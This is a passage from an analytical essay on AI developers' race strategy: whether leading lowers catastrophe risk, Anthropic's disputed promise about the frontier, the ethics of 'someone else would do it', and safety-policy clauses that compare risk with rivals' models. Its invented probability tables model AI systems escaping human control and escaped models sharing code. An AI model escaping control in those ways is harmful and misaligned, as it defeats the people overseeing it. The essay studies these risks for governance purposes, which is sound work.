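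Google's version of the argument is mostly about which countries lead. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI. At the same time, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, so it argued for leading while weakening a safeguard. Hassabis has also said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer, and that others forced the pace. He told the Guardian in 2025 that more projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could have come first.

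### When leading lowers the risk

Amodei says that Anthropic's founders aimed to make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Leading can be judged in the same way, by comparing the risk with and without it. Suppose one developer will matter most to whether a catastrophe happens, for example because it builds the first AI that could escape human control. Write r_self for the risk if that developer is the careful company, and r_other for the risk if it is another company. Let q be the amount by which leading raises the chance that the careful company is the one that matters, and a the risk that a faster race adds. Leading lowers the risk only if

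**q × (r_other − r_self) > a**

A commenter in an online debate about Anthropic imagined an employee who thinks AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone if Anthropic builds AGI and a 30% chance if another company does. Another participant objected, and the commenter agreed, that the benefit of Anthropic's work is not simply the 15-point difference, because Anthropic might not be first and others would build AGI anyway. The formula corrects for this with q.

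Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if a careful company's AI determines the outcome and 30% if a less careful rival's does. The careful company has a 20% chance of determining the outcome if it hangs back and a 40% chance if it leads. If it hangs back, the total risk is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 30% = 27%. If it leads, the risk is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%, plus whatever the faster race adds. Leading therefore increases the total risk if the faster race adds more than 3 percentage points, even though the careful company is half as dangerous as its rival.

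Leading has a larger benefit if it also persuades the other companies to be more careful. If their risk falls from 30% to 28%, the total risk falls to 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 28% = 22.8%, and the race could add up to 4.2 points before it cancelled the gain. But this influence also makes it less important who leads. If the rivals adopted all of the careful company's precautions, r_other would equal r_self and that company would no longer need to stay in front.

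The formula works much better for a catastrophe that depends on one decisive model than for one that criminals cause with whatever model they can get. Criminals can attack the hospital with GLM-5.2 even if a more careful company has a better model. For that kind of harm, q is close to zero, and a careful leader can reduce the danger only by improving other companies' safeguards or helping the hospital defend itself.

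The benefit also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that safety might be nearly solved already, might take a great deal of work, or might be impossible. The table gives invented figures for each possibility, with q at 0.2.

| How hard safety is | Risk if another company matters | Risk if the careful company matters | Benefit of leading, before the faster race |
|---|---|---|---|
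| Easy | 2% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| Hard but possible | 30% | 15% | 3 points |
| Practically impossible | 90% | 88% | 0.4 points |

Leading helps most when success depends on careful work. If safety is easy, almost anyone will manage it, and if it is impossible, a careful company will fail too. Anthropic wrote that it should act as if the worst case may be true until it has good evidence otherwise. In the worst case, the strongest reason to work on frontier models is to gather proof of the danger and raise the alarm, which does not require selling the best model.

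### Who would lead instead?

The risk r_other should describe the company that would take over, not the most reckless one. If Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI or Google would probably lead, and their grades in the Future of Life Institute's index are much closer to Anthropic's than to those of xAI or DeepSeek. Nobody can convert these grades into probabilities of catastrophe, but suppose the likely replacement carries an 18% risk and the careful company 15%. With q at 0.2, leading lowers the risk by only 0.6 percentage points.

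The argument about China has the same weakness when one American company uses it. The leading American companies are usually closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals, so if one fell back, the others would normally still be ahead of China. The argument supports keeping at least one capable developer in a democratic country, but it is strong for a particular company only if its rivals are about to drop out too. It also supports ways of keeping the lead that don't require American companies to build faster. Anthropic, for example, wants tighter limits on chip exports to China and action against companies that train on the outputs of American models.

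Some defenders of Anthropic argue that if every researcher who worries about catastrophe refuses to work on frontier models, those who remain will care less about safety, and progress will hardly slow down. This makes sense if many people could fill the vacant jobs. Others reply that several of the most important advances came from a few exceptional researchers whom nobody would have replaced quickly. They also think that if a successful company closed for fear of causing a catastrophe, the closure would alarm the public and the staff of rival companies more than years of published research.

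### Every company can say it

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to build AI more carefully. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. Each time, founders who distrusted the existing developers added another competitor.

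Suppose three companies each sincerely believe that their own risk of causing a catastrophe is 15% and everyone else's is 30%. Each thinks that leading will raise its chance of determining the outcome by 20 percentage points, which would lower the total risk by 3 points, and that the faster race will add 2 points. Each therefore expects to lower the total risk by 1 point. But suppose all three are in fact equally careful, and the true risk is 25% for each. Then it makes no difference which of them determines the outcome, and if each adds 2 points by racing, the total risk rises from 25% to 31%.

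A company's judgement of its own carefulness is also unreliable because it knows its own precautions in detail and sees its rivals mostly through their failures. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position gains a great deal by concluding that the world is safer when it leads.

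These facts are grounds for checking the estimate, but they don't show that it is wrong. One company can be more careful than the others even though all of them say they are, and outside tests of models and reviews of safety practices can help show which one is. A company's case would be more convincing if it published the estimates behind its decision, including how much it thinks its releases speed up the field, and said what result would make it stop. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a much higher bar for stopping than the formula sets, because leading can increase the risk even when safe AI is possible.

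### Could a close second do as well?

Defenders of leading often compare it with giving up, which makes it look better than comparing it with being second would. The invented figures below use the same risks of 15% and 30%.

| Strategy of the careful company | Chance that it is the one that matters | Risk before the faster race | Added by the faster race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0% | 30% | 0 points | 30% |
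| Stay a close second | 30% | 25.5% | 1 point | 26.5% |
| Lead | 40% | 24% | 4 points | 28% |

Leading is better than giving up here, but staying a close second is better than both. If leading added only 2 points, the total would be 26%, and leading would be better than staying a close second. The result depends on how much a company gains by moving from second place to first, and that gain is harder to argue for than the gain from being in the race at all.

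Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still drive the race to the top, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. If he is right about the practices, the gap between r_other and r_self is small, so the risk from even a little extra speed would outweigh it.

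The main reply is that second place is hard to hold. Training costs billions of dollars, and a company with a weaker product may earn too little to pay for the next model. The lead changes every few weeks, so a company that aims to be three months behind might end up a year behind. One critic of Anthropic guesses that a model 25% worse would not be much less profitable, but gives no evidence for this. A company could also build the best model and keep it private for research. This slows the race as long as rivals don't find out, but the company loses revenue, and a private model can still be dangerous inside the company.

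How much a leader adds to the race is uncertain. Formal models of races differ on how rivals respond to each other, and the history of o1 suggests that one release can make a follower's model arrive months sooner. One participant in the online debate guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, AGI might come five to ten years later. Because that guess covers all three companies together, we can infer little from it about what any one of them adds while the other two continue.

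### Claude 3 and the promise not to push the frontier

In March 2024, Anthropic released its Claude 3 models, which dismayed people who had supported the company because they thought it would stay slightly behind the frontier. Anthropic said the models set new industry benchmarks and that the largest, Opus, beat its peers on most common tests. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise not to push the frontier.

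The evidence for a promise comes mainly from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Amodei that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen said he had a similar impression after talking with Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell only its second-best and wait for a competitor to move first. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were both weaker than GPT-4 when released, which was consistent with that policy.

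Amodei's public remarks were vaguer. In a 2022 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than others, but that it needed models reasonably close to the best for its safety work. In a 2023 interview, he said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that followed ChatGPT. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI abilities and gave this as a reason for withholding some research and being careful with demonstrations, but it did not promise to stay behind. A leaked presentation to investors said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds.

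Anthropic's defenders gave two answers. One employee said that, before joining, he had never understood the company to have ruled out advancing the frontier. He saw its strategy as thinking carefully about releases and improving its models for the sake of safety. He added that after September 2023, the Responsible Scaling Policy had replaced this loose approach with explicit limits. Others argued that Claude 3 did not advance the frontier much, since GPT-4 was a year old and Opus was only slightly better than it on most tests and worse than a later version of GPT-4 on some. However, Opus did take the top place from GPT-4 in Epoch AI's index.

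The private recollections agree with each other and come from people who had no obvious reason to invent them, so Amodei probably did give the impression that Anthropic would not lead with its releases, though no public document shows a binding promise. If the strategy changed after ChatGPT intensified the race, Anthropic could have said so and explained why, but it did not. Some people may have invested in the company or joined it because they believed it would hold back, and they deserved to know.

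In 2023 Anthropic justified its work on large models mainly by saying that research requires models near the frontier. Since then it has often led, and to justify that it has to show that leading does more to improve its influence or the world's safety than to speed up the race. Claude 3's effect on the race is hard to find. OpenAI cut short its testing of GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3's release, but reports linked the hurry to Google's conference, not to Claude 3.

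### If I don't do it, someone else will

Many people reject this excuse even when someone less careful really would lead instead. It rests on replaceability, the claim that an act makes little difference because someone else would have done it. Suppose any of three companies would have built the same dangerous model within a month. Under the but-for test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without a given company, none of them contributed much to the danger, although together they made it certain.

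Bernard Williams illustrated the difficulty with an example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health with small children, and he can't find work. A colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who judges actions only by their results would tell George to accept, since the research would go more slowly with him there. Williams objected to treating this as obvious. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, and that judging only by results requires George to treat his deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation.

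An AI company that leads for safety's sake is in George's position, except that George would do less harm by working more slowly than his replacement, while the company has to advance at least as fast as its rivals to keep its lead. Often it also has to hire their staff, attract more money and show customers something new. If George could keep his job only by producing weapons faster than the zealous chemist, much of the reason for taking it would disappear. A company that says somebody else would have built the same model anyway is therefore claiming both that its presence changes how carefully the industry works and that it barely changes how fast. Both may be true, but success in the market makes the second claim harder to believe.

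Jonathan Glover was more willing than Williams to judge by results. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go hungry again, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover concluded that tiny harms must count, or the bandits could leave the village hungry without any of them doing wrong. The same applies to a company that speeds up the race by only a few days, if several companies do this many times.

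Glover thought that the excuse that someone else would do it anyway could sometimes be sound, but that people should first consider the side effects. Refusing can encourage others to refuse, and accepting can make a practice look normal. He was unsympathetic to a principle he drew from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me, when following it would leave other people worse off.

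Some critics of AI companies apply a stricter version of that principle. Even if several people are planning to murder Bob, they say, you may not make your own attempt in a way that is less likely to succeed. They think building something that might kill everyone is likewise forbidden, whatever others do. Defenders reply that Bob's would-be killers intend his death, while AI companies hope to avoid a catastrophe and produce great benefits. They also point out that few people expect a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because a country keeps nuclear weapons mainly to deter enemies from using theirs, and building a stronger AI model does not obviously deter anyone from building another.

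### Experiments on the excuse

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested how people behave when their own choice may not matter. Participants could take money and agree to the killing of a mouse, or give up the money and save the mouse. The mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if anyone in the group chose the money.

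A little under half of the people who decided alone agreed to have mice killed for money, compared with nearly 60% of those in groups. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were more willing to take the money, which explained much of the difference. A second experiment used a charity instead of mice and found the same pattern, which grew stronger with repetition.

Each person in a group had good reason to think refusing the money would not save the mice. If each of the other seven had a 50% chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refused was 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Someone who cared only about the result would almost always have taken the money. Around 40% still refused, so many people do not accept that a harm is excusable because others will cause it anyway.

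Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied the excuse more directly in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They compared situations in which a participant's refusal would prevent a selfish act with situations in which another participant could do it instead. Having a possible replacement made participants more likely to act selfishly only when people did not broadly agree that the act was immoral.

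The AI industry is probably closer to the second case, since its members disagree about whether building frontier models is wrong. But the experiments leave out the most important part of the companies' defence. Participants who took the money did not claim that they would kill the mouse more humanely than the next person, or that they would use the money to protect other mice. The results show that people readily use replaceability to excuse selfish choices, which is a reason to distrust the excuse from a company that profits by it, but they don't show whether the company is right about the risk.

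## Should a follower answer only for the risk it adds?

Several AI companies have written a version of "someone else would do it anyway" into their safety policies. These policies let a company measure a new model's marginal risk against a rival's model. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, the new one counts as adding little risk, and the company may decide it needs fewer safeguards.

Suppose a country suffers 10 serious cyberattacks a year before any model is good at hacking. A leader releases one with weak safeguards, and the number rises to 30. A follower then releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, but the number rises only to 32 because most criminals who wanted help already have it. If each company answers only for the attacks it adds, the leader is responsible for 20 and the follower for 2, although the follower's model would also have added 20 if it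 had come out first. A company policy that uses this measure therefore assigns responsibility according to the order of release.

The follower answers for little of the risk only if its model is no easier to misuse than the leader's. If the leader had used strong safeguards, its model might have raised the number of attacks from 10 to 14. The follower's poorly protected model would then have raised it from 14 to 32, so the follower would answer for 18 attacks and the leader for 4. A competitor baseline therefore assigns most of the risk to the company that first makes an ability available to criminals, which may not be the frontier leader. If nobody had published an open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.2 before Z.ai did, Z.ai would answer for much of the added risk, and the next company to publish a similar model would answer for almost none.

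A company already selling its model can make the same argument. Once both weakly protected models are available, withdrawing either one would reduce attacks only from 32 to 30 a year. Each company can then say that it adds only 2 attacks a year, although the two models together add 22.

### What the companies wrote

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the London research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines companies' safety frameworks for this reasoning. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

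| Company | Version | Wording | What it compares the model with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | A rival's model without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | A rival's model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied" | The precautions of the whole industry |
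| Meta | February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | A world without Meta's model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "currently available open-weights models" | Existing tools and information |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Public research and tools |

Anthropic's clause grew broader over time. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the total risk from AI and press the American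 government to regulate.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It said it would first rigorously confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would also announce any change, check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

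Google DeepMind reasons a little differently, arguing that some precautions protect society only if every relevant company takes them. It also allows itself to lower a model's protection against theft if similarly capable public models have weaker security.

Meta's definition is the most lenient to a company with close rivals. Under it, a model is critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not happen without it (the but-for test). If two companies have equally dangerous models and criminals could use either, neither model meets the definition.

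Amazon's wording is weaker evidence because the only existing tool it mentions is internet search, so the company may not have had rivals' models in mind. Stelling and colleagues also noticed that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

At least three of the six documents have changed or are changing. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 with one that still takes rivals' conduct into account, and Meta has published a more detailed framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting that framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI may drop the clause, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI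 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes the wider changes as a tightening of standards.

Williams and colleagues give no example of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses, so their warnings are about what the clauses permit. OpenAI's most prominent recent decision was to call for stronger safeguards. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra needed them and was the company's first model to reach its Critical level of hacking ability. This was a weak test of the clause, because no rival is known to have released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

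### Three things a company would have to show

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards without adding risk has to establish three facts, and the frameworks don't explain how.

A follower that wants to answer only for the risk it adds must show that its rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Companies find it hard to judge the danger of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it had not yet worked out whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival's model from outside may have to rely on press releases and test scores that exaggerate the model's ability or aren't comparable with its own. If it overestimates the rival, it will lower its safeguards for no good reason.

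It must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some of their precautions secret, and an outsider who sees a model refuse a request can't tell whether the company also monitors accounts. Two companies can also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

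Both tasks are much easier if the rival's model is open-weight, because any company can test it directly and private copies have no hidden monitoring. The clauses are therefore easiest to apply to followers that publish their model weights, and hardest between the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. OpenAI's word is "meaningfully" and Anthropic's is "small", and neither company gives a number.

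The company needs to be right about all three. If it had an 80% chance of judging each one correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Its mistakes are also likely to favor weaker safeguards, because these save money and companies tend to think well of their own precautions.

### More users and more models

A company that judged its rival perfectly could still add risk by copying it. Williams and colleagues say the total risk stays the same only if it doesn't grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, and if the models are no more dangerous together than apart.

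Harm from a model's own mistakes usually grows with use. Suppose a poorly protected model gives dangerously bad medical advice to one user in 100,000 each year. A follower with 5 million users would harm 50 people a year. If a leader with 500 million users cited the follower's conduct to justify lowering its own safeguards to match, it would harm 5,000, a hundred times as many.

Loss of control raises the same problem as bad medical advice, but it could be catastrophic. If each of two companies' models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The follower's risk adds to the leader's. Williams and colleagues also note that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make the combined risk greater than the sum of the two. For this kind of danger, a rival's carelessness is therefore no reason for a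 company to relax its own precautions.

The argument works better for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help elsewhere may not need a second source. But that depends on whether criminals actually switch to the less protected model. Suppose 200 people want to carry out an attack. Those who use the leader's model succeed 10% of the time, and those who use the follower's succeed 60% of the time. The effect of the leader's stronger safeguards is then:

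**attacks prevented = attackers who stay with the leader's model × difference in success rates**

If all 200 switch to the follower's model, 120 succeed, and the leader's safeguards prevent no attacks. If 100 stay with the leader, 10 of them succeed, compared with 60 if the leader copied the follower, so the safeguards prevent 50 attacks.

Williams and colleagues think some criminals would stay with the leader's model. They may not know which model is least protected and may use the most famous one. Moving from a chatbot on a website to an open-weight model also takes some technical skill and suitable computers. A well-organised group would probably have both, so the leader's safeguards may mostly stop amateurs. That still helps a good deal if most of the people who would try are amateurs.

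Criminals can also split a harmful task between models, according to research by Erik Jones and others that Williams and colleagues cite. They can give the difficult parts that look innocent to a strong, well-protected model and the openly malicious parts to a weaker one that refuses nothing. A leader that lowered its safeguards would give these criminals a strong model for both parts, even though a poorly protected model was already available.

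### Five per cent at a time

Suppose every company releases a model only if it is at most 5% more dangerous than the latest model on the market. If ten companies release models one after another and each uses its full allowance, the tenth model will be about 63% more dangerous than the model on the market before the first release (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every company followed the rule.

The increase is more than ten times 5% because each step starts from a higher level of risk. Later companies therefore get larger allowances: the first can add 5% of the original risk, and the tenth can add 7.8%. The risk also compounds quickly in a crowded field. If each new leader had used a 5% allowance at the 17 changes of lead on Epoch AI's index, the risk would have more than doubled (1.05¹⁷ = 2.29).

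This is the most that the rule would allow, not a forecast, since companies may not use their full allowance and better safeguards can reduce the risk between releases. But nobody can measure catastrophic risk to within 5%, so a company could exceed its allowance without noticing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has warned of "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues.

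Standards could also fall suddenly. Suppose five companies block 90% of dangerous requests and a sixth blocks 40%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would let it drop to 41%, while Anthropic's 2025 clause, which contained no such promise, would have let it drop to 40%. OpenAI's condition prevents a company from becoming the least protective, but every company could still end up close to that level. A small, careless follower could therefore lower the standard for companies with a hundred times as many users.

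### The case for comparing with rivals

Companies have some good reasons to consider what others have released. Safeguards take money and time, and OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. If almost every attacker would switch to an unprotected model, that effort might do more good elsewhere, such as helping hospitals repair their software. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk, because testers can compare two models directly.

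Google's point about shared precautions is strongest for theft. If ten companies hold equally dangerous models and one has poor security, a thief will steal that company's model, so the other nine companies' security achieves less than it should. But this is a better argument for making all ten secure their models than for letting nine relax their security.

European transport regulators use a similar comparison under a French principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But this minimum rises as the technology improves, and a railway company could not use it to justify bad brakes by pointing to a competitor's worse ones. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its rules because another airline has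 had more fatal accidents.

Biosafety is a closer parallel. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the extra risk from one more fairly low. A follower resembles that additional laboratory, while a leader resembles one that introduces a new virus and the new dangers it brings. However, the additional laboratory still has to work under strict supervision, and it can't use weaker containment just because another laboratory's is weak. Regulators could treat a follower in AI the same way, with less scrutiny of whether it should build the model but the same safeguards once it has.

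Lowering safeguards to match a rival could also be legally risky. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who breathes in asbestos at five different mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, because the other four took none. Courts in some places would hold all five liable anyway. A company that had installed a safeguard and later removed it would have a particularly weak defense, since it could hardly claim not to have foreseen the danger.

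### The European code's similar models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show that they are doing so by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under the code, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, its developer may skip outside testing before release and need not give independent evaluators access afterwards or publish a summary of its safety report.

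To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, or know of any difference that would materially raise the risk. The earlier model must itself be safe, meaning that it came out before the code or that a full assessment found its risks acceptable. If the earlier model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped.

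The code lets a developer do less because an earlier model is safe, whereas the companies' clauses let a company do less because a rival's model is dangerous.

A follower can rarely use a leader's model for this comparison. The developer must know a great deal about the earlier model's design, abilities and safeguards, and the code assumes this knowledge only for the developer's own models and for others whose full details, including the parameters, are available to the developer. Anthropic does not share these details with Z.ai. The provision is therefore mainly useful within a single company. In a talk called *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, describes a company that trains three models of different sizes at once. If it can show that the largest is safe and gives the smaller two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for those two.

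The code does compare competitors in its rules on theft. Its security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief could get a better model for free. By publishing GLM-5.2, Z.ai may therefore have freed every European signatory with a weaker model from the duty to guard it. The frontier leader can't use this exemption unless the best model in the world is open-weight, so it has to pay for security while followers further back may not have to.

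Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether European law allows such comparisons for safeguards against misuse. One of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the code as a vice-chair. A signatory may release a model only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a company could argue that little risk stems from its model if a rival's is just as dangerous. But the code also requires companies to define levels of danger mainly by a model's abilities, which don't change when a competitor releases another model. That is a good reason to reject the argument.

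### Other ways to set the limit

A regulator could instead use a fixed past baseline, an absolute threshold or a common limit. The table applies each of these to the country that had 10 attacks per year before the leader and the follower released their models.

| Rule | What the leader answers for | What the follower answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor baseline | 20 added attacks | 2 added attacks |
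| Fixed past baseline | 20 added attacks | 20 added attacks |
| Absolute threshold | The safeguards required for this ability | The same safeguards |
| Common limit of 10 added attacks | 5, if the two share it equally | 5, if the two share it equally |

A fixed past baseline compares every model with the same earlier world. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet legal requirements, uses one for biological and chemical weapons. It compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. A rival's newer model therefore can't make OpenAI's look harmless, and risk can't creep up unnoticed from one release to the next.

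This moves much of the burden from the leader to the follower, which has to justify its model as if nobody else had built one. It can be wasteful if criminals already have the same help, and the waste grows with each year after 2021. It also divides the blame poorly, because the two companies would answer for 40 attacks when they had added only 22.

An absolute threshold requires certain safeguards for any model with a given capability, whoever builds it and whatever else is on the market. The same document uses this approach for hacking. Its highest tier covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The leader and the follower face the same standard, but meeting it usually takes the follower less work because it can copy tests and safeguards that the leader had to invent.

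However, thresholds apply to one model at a time, so they don't limit the combined risk. If ten developers each keep their own independent risk of a catastrophe at 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each would have to stay at roughly 0.1%.

A common limit on the total risk from all developers deals with this directly, as a national cap on pollution does, but someone has to divide it. If the allowance is first come, first served, the leader can use all of it and shut the followers out, which is the opposite of what happens under a competitor baseline. If companies share it equally, the leader's allowance shrinks whenever another follower enters, even if the leader has changed nothing. The regulator could give larger shares to companies whose models do more good, but it would have to decide what counts as good.

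Any version of the limit needs an authority that can estimate each model's risk and block its release. If the limit covered American companies but not Chinese ones, a single open-weight release from Z.ai could use up the allowance, and the American companies would have to either stop or ignore the limit.

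## What does being ahead oblige a developer to do?

Limits like these would depend on what a company's model can do, so being ahead would add no duty. But the duty to reduce risk often falls on whoever is best placed to act. A frontier leader is well placed because it can slow down for a while without falling behind, which no other developer can do, and because it meets new dangers first.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why the same companies keep encountering new dangers first. Training a model to a given level gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Suppose a model with a certain hacking ability costs $1 billion to train this year and the cost halves every year. In two years, a company with $250 million will be able to train one, while a company with $1 billion will be able to train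 a model that would have cost $4 billion at the start. The old ability spreads to poorer developers while the richest ones move on to abilities nobody has seen. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest spenders should test for new dangers and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for these abilities to become widely available.

This argument leaves open how much time there will be. Companies that spend similar amounts should reach new abilities at about the same time, which fits the short leads among the American companies.

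A leader can use its lead to make its own model safer or to help everyone else prepare. Making the model safer only takes time, but helping others prepare means warning them, which also alerts rivals. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave it to a small group of trusted organisations, software owners could begin repairs, but every rival learned what was possible. The lead protects the public only while the leader keeps control of its model. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

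### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a like-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would help that project instead of competing with it. The promise applies when OpenAI is behind. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on this promise, and it decides for itself which rivals have similar values and how close they are to AGI. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reports that OpenAI thought GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI. If OpenAI is right, no rival reached AGI first, and the promise probably lapsed without taking effect. If OpenAI is wrong, the promise still stands, and Anthropic, whose models score about as well, is an obvious candidate for its help.

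Anthropic's promises are more detailed. An appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do in three situations.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
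| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better precaution | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

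Anthropic's promise to delay a model until it is safe enough applies only while the company has a significant lead. Suppose it needs six months to make a model safe enough, leads by four months, and no longer considers its lead significant at two months. It would delay for two months and then go ahead with four months of safety work undone. Anthropic gives no number for "significant", so outsiders can't tell when it would stop waiting.

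None of the three promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is perhaps the most likely situation. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

The bar for a "highly capable" model is also very high. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic would consider the bar met in AI research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider the bar met if the pace of AI progress doubled, automated research were a plausible cause, and the trend pointed to further acceleration. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

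Anthropic may already be fairly close to that second condition. According to Tech Trenches, METR's staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained about 80% of the speed-up. This doesn't show that Anthropic has met the condition, because the policy concerns overall ability, which may be improving more slowly than performance on well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

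Even if a model met this condition, Anthropic would need clear evidence about its rivals' plans before the promise to delay took effect. AI companies can only guess what their rivals have in-house, and the usual lead is short. A company that isn't sure it leads has no obligation under this promise, so the promise may never take effect.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied a pause if the company could not put the precautions in place. The new version leaves that language out.

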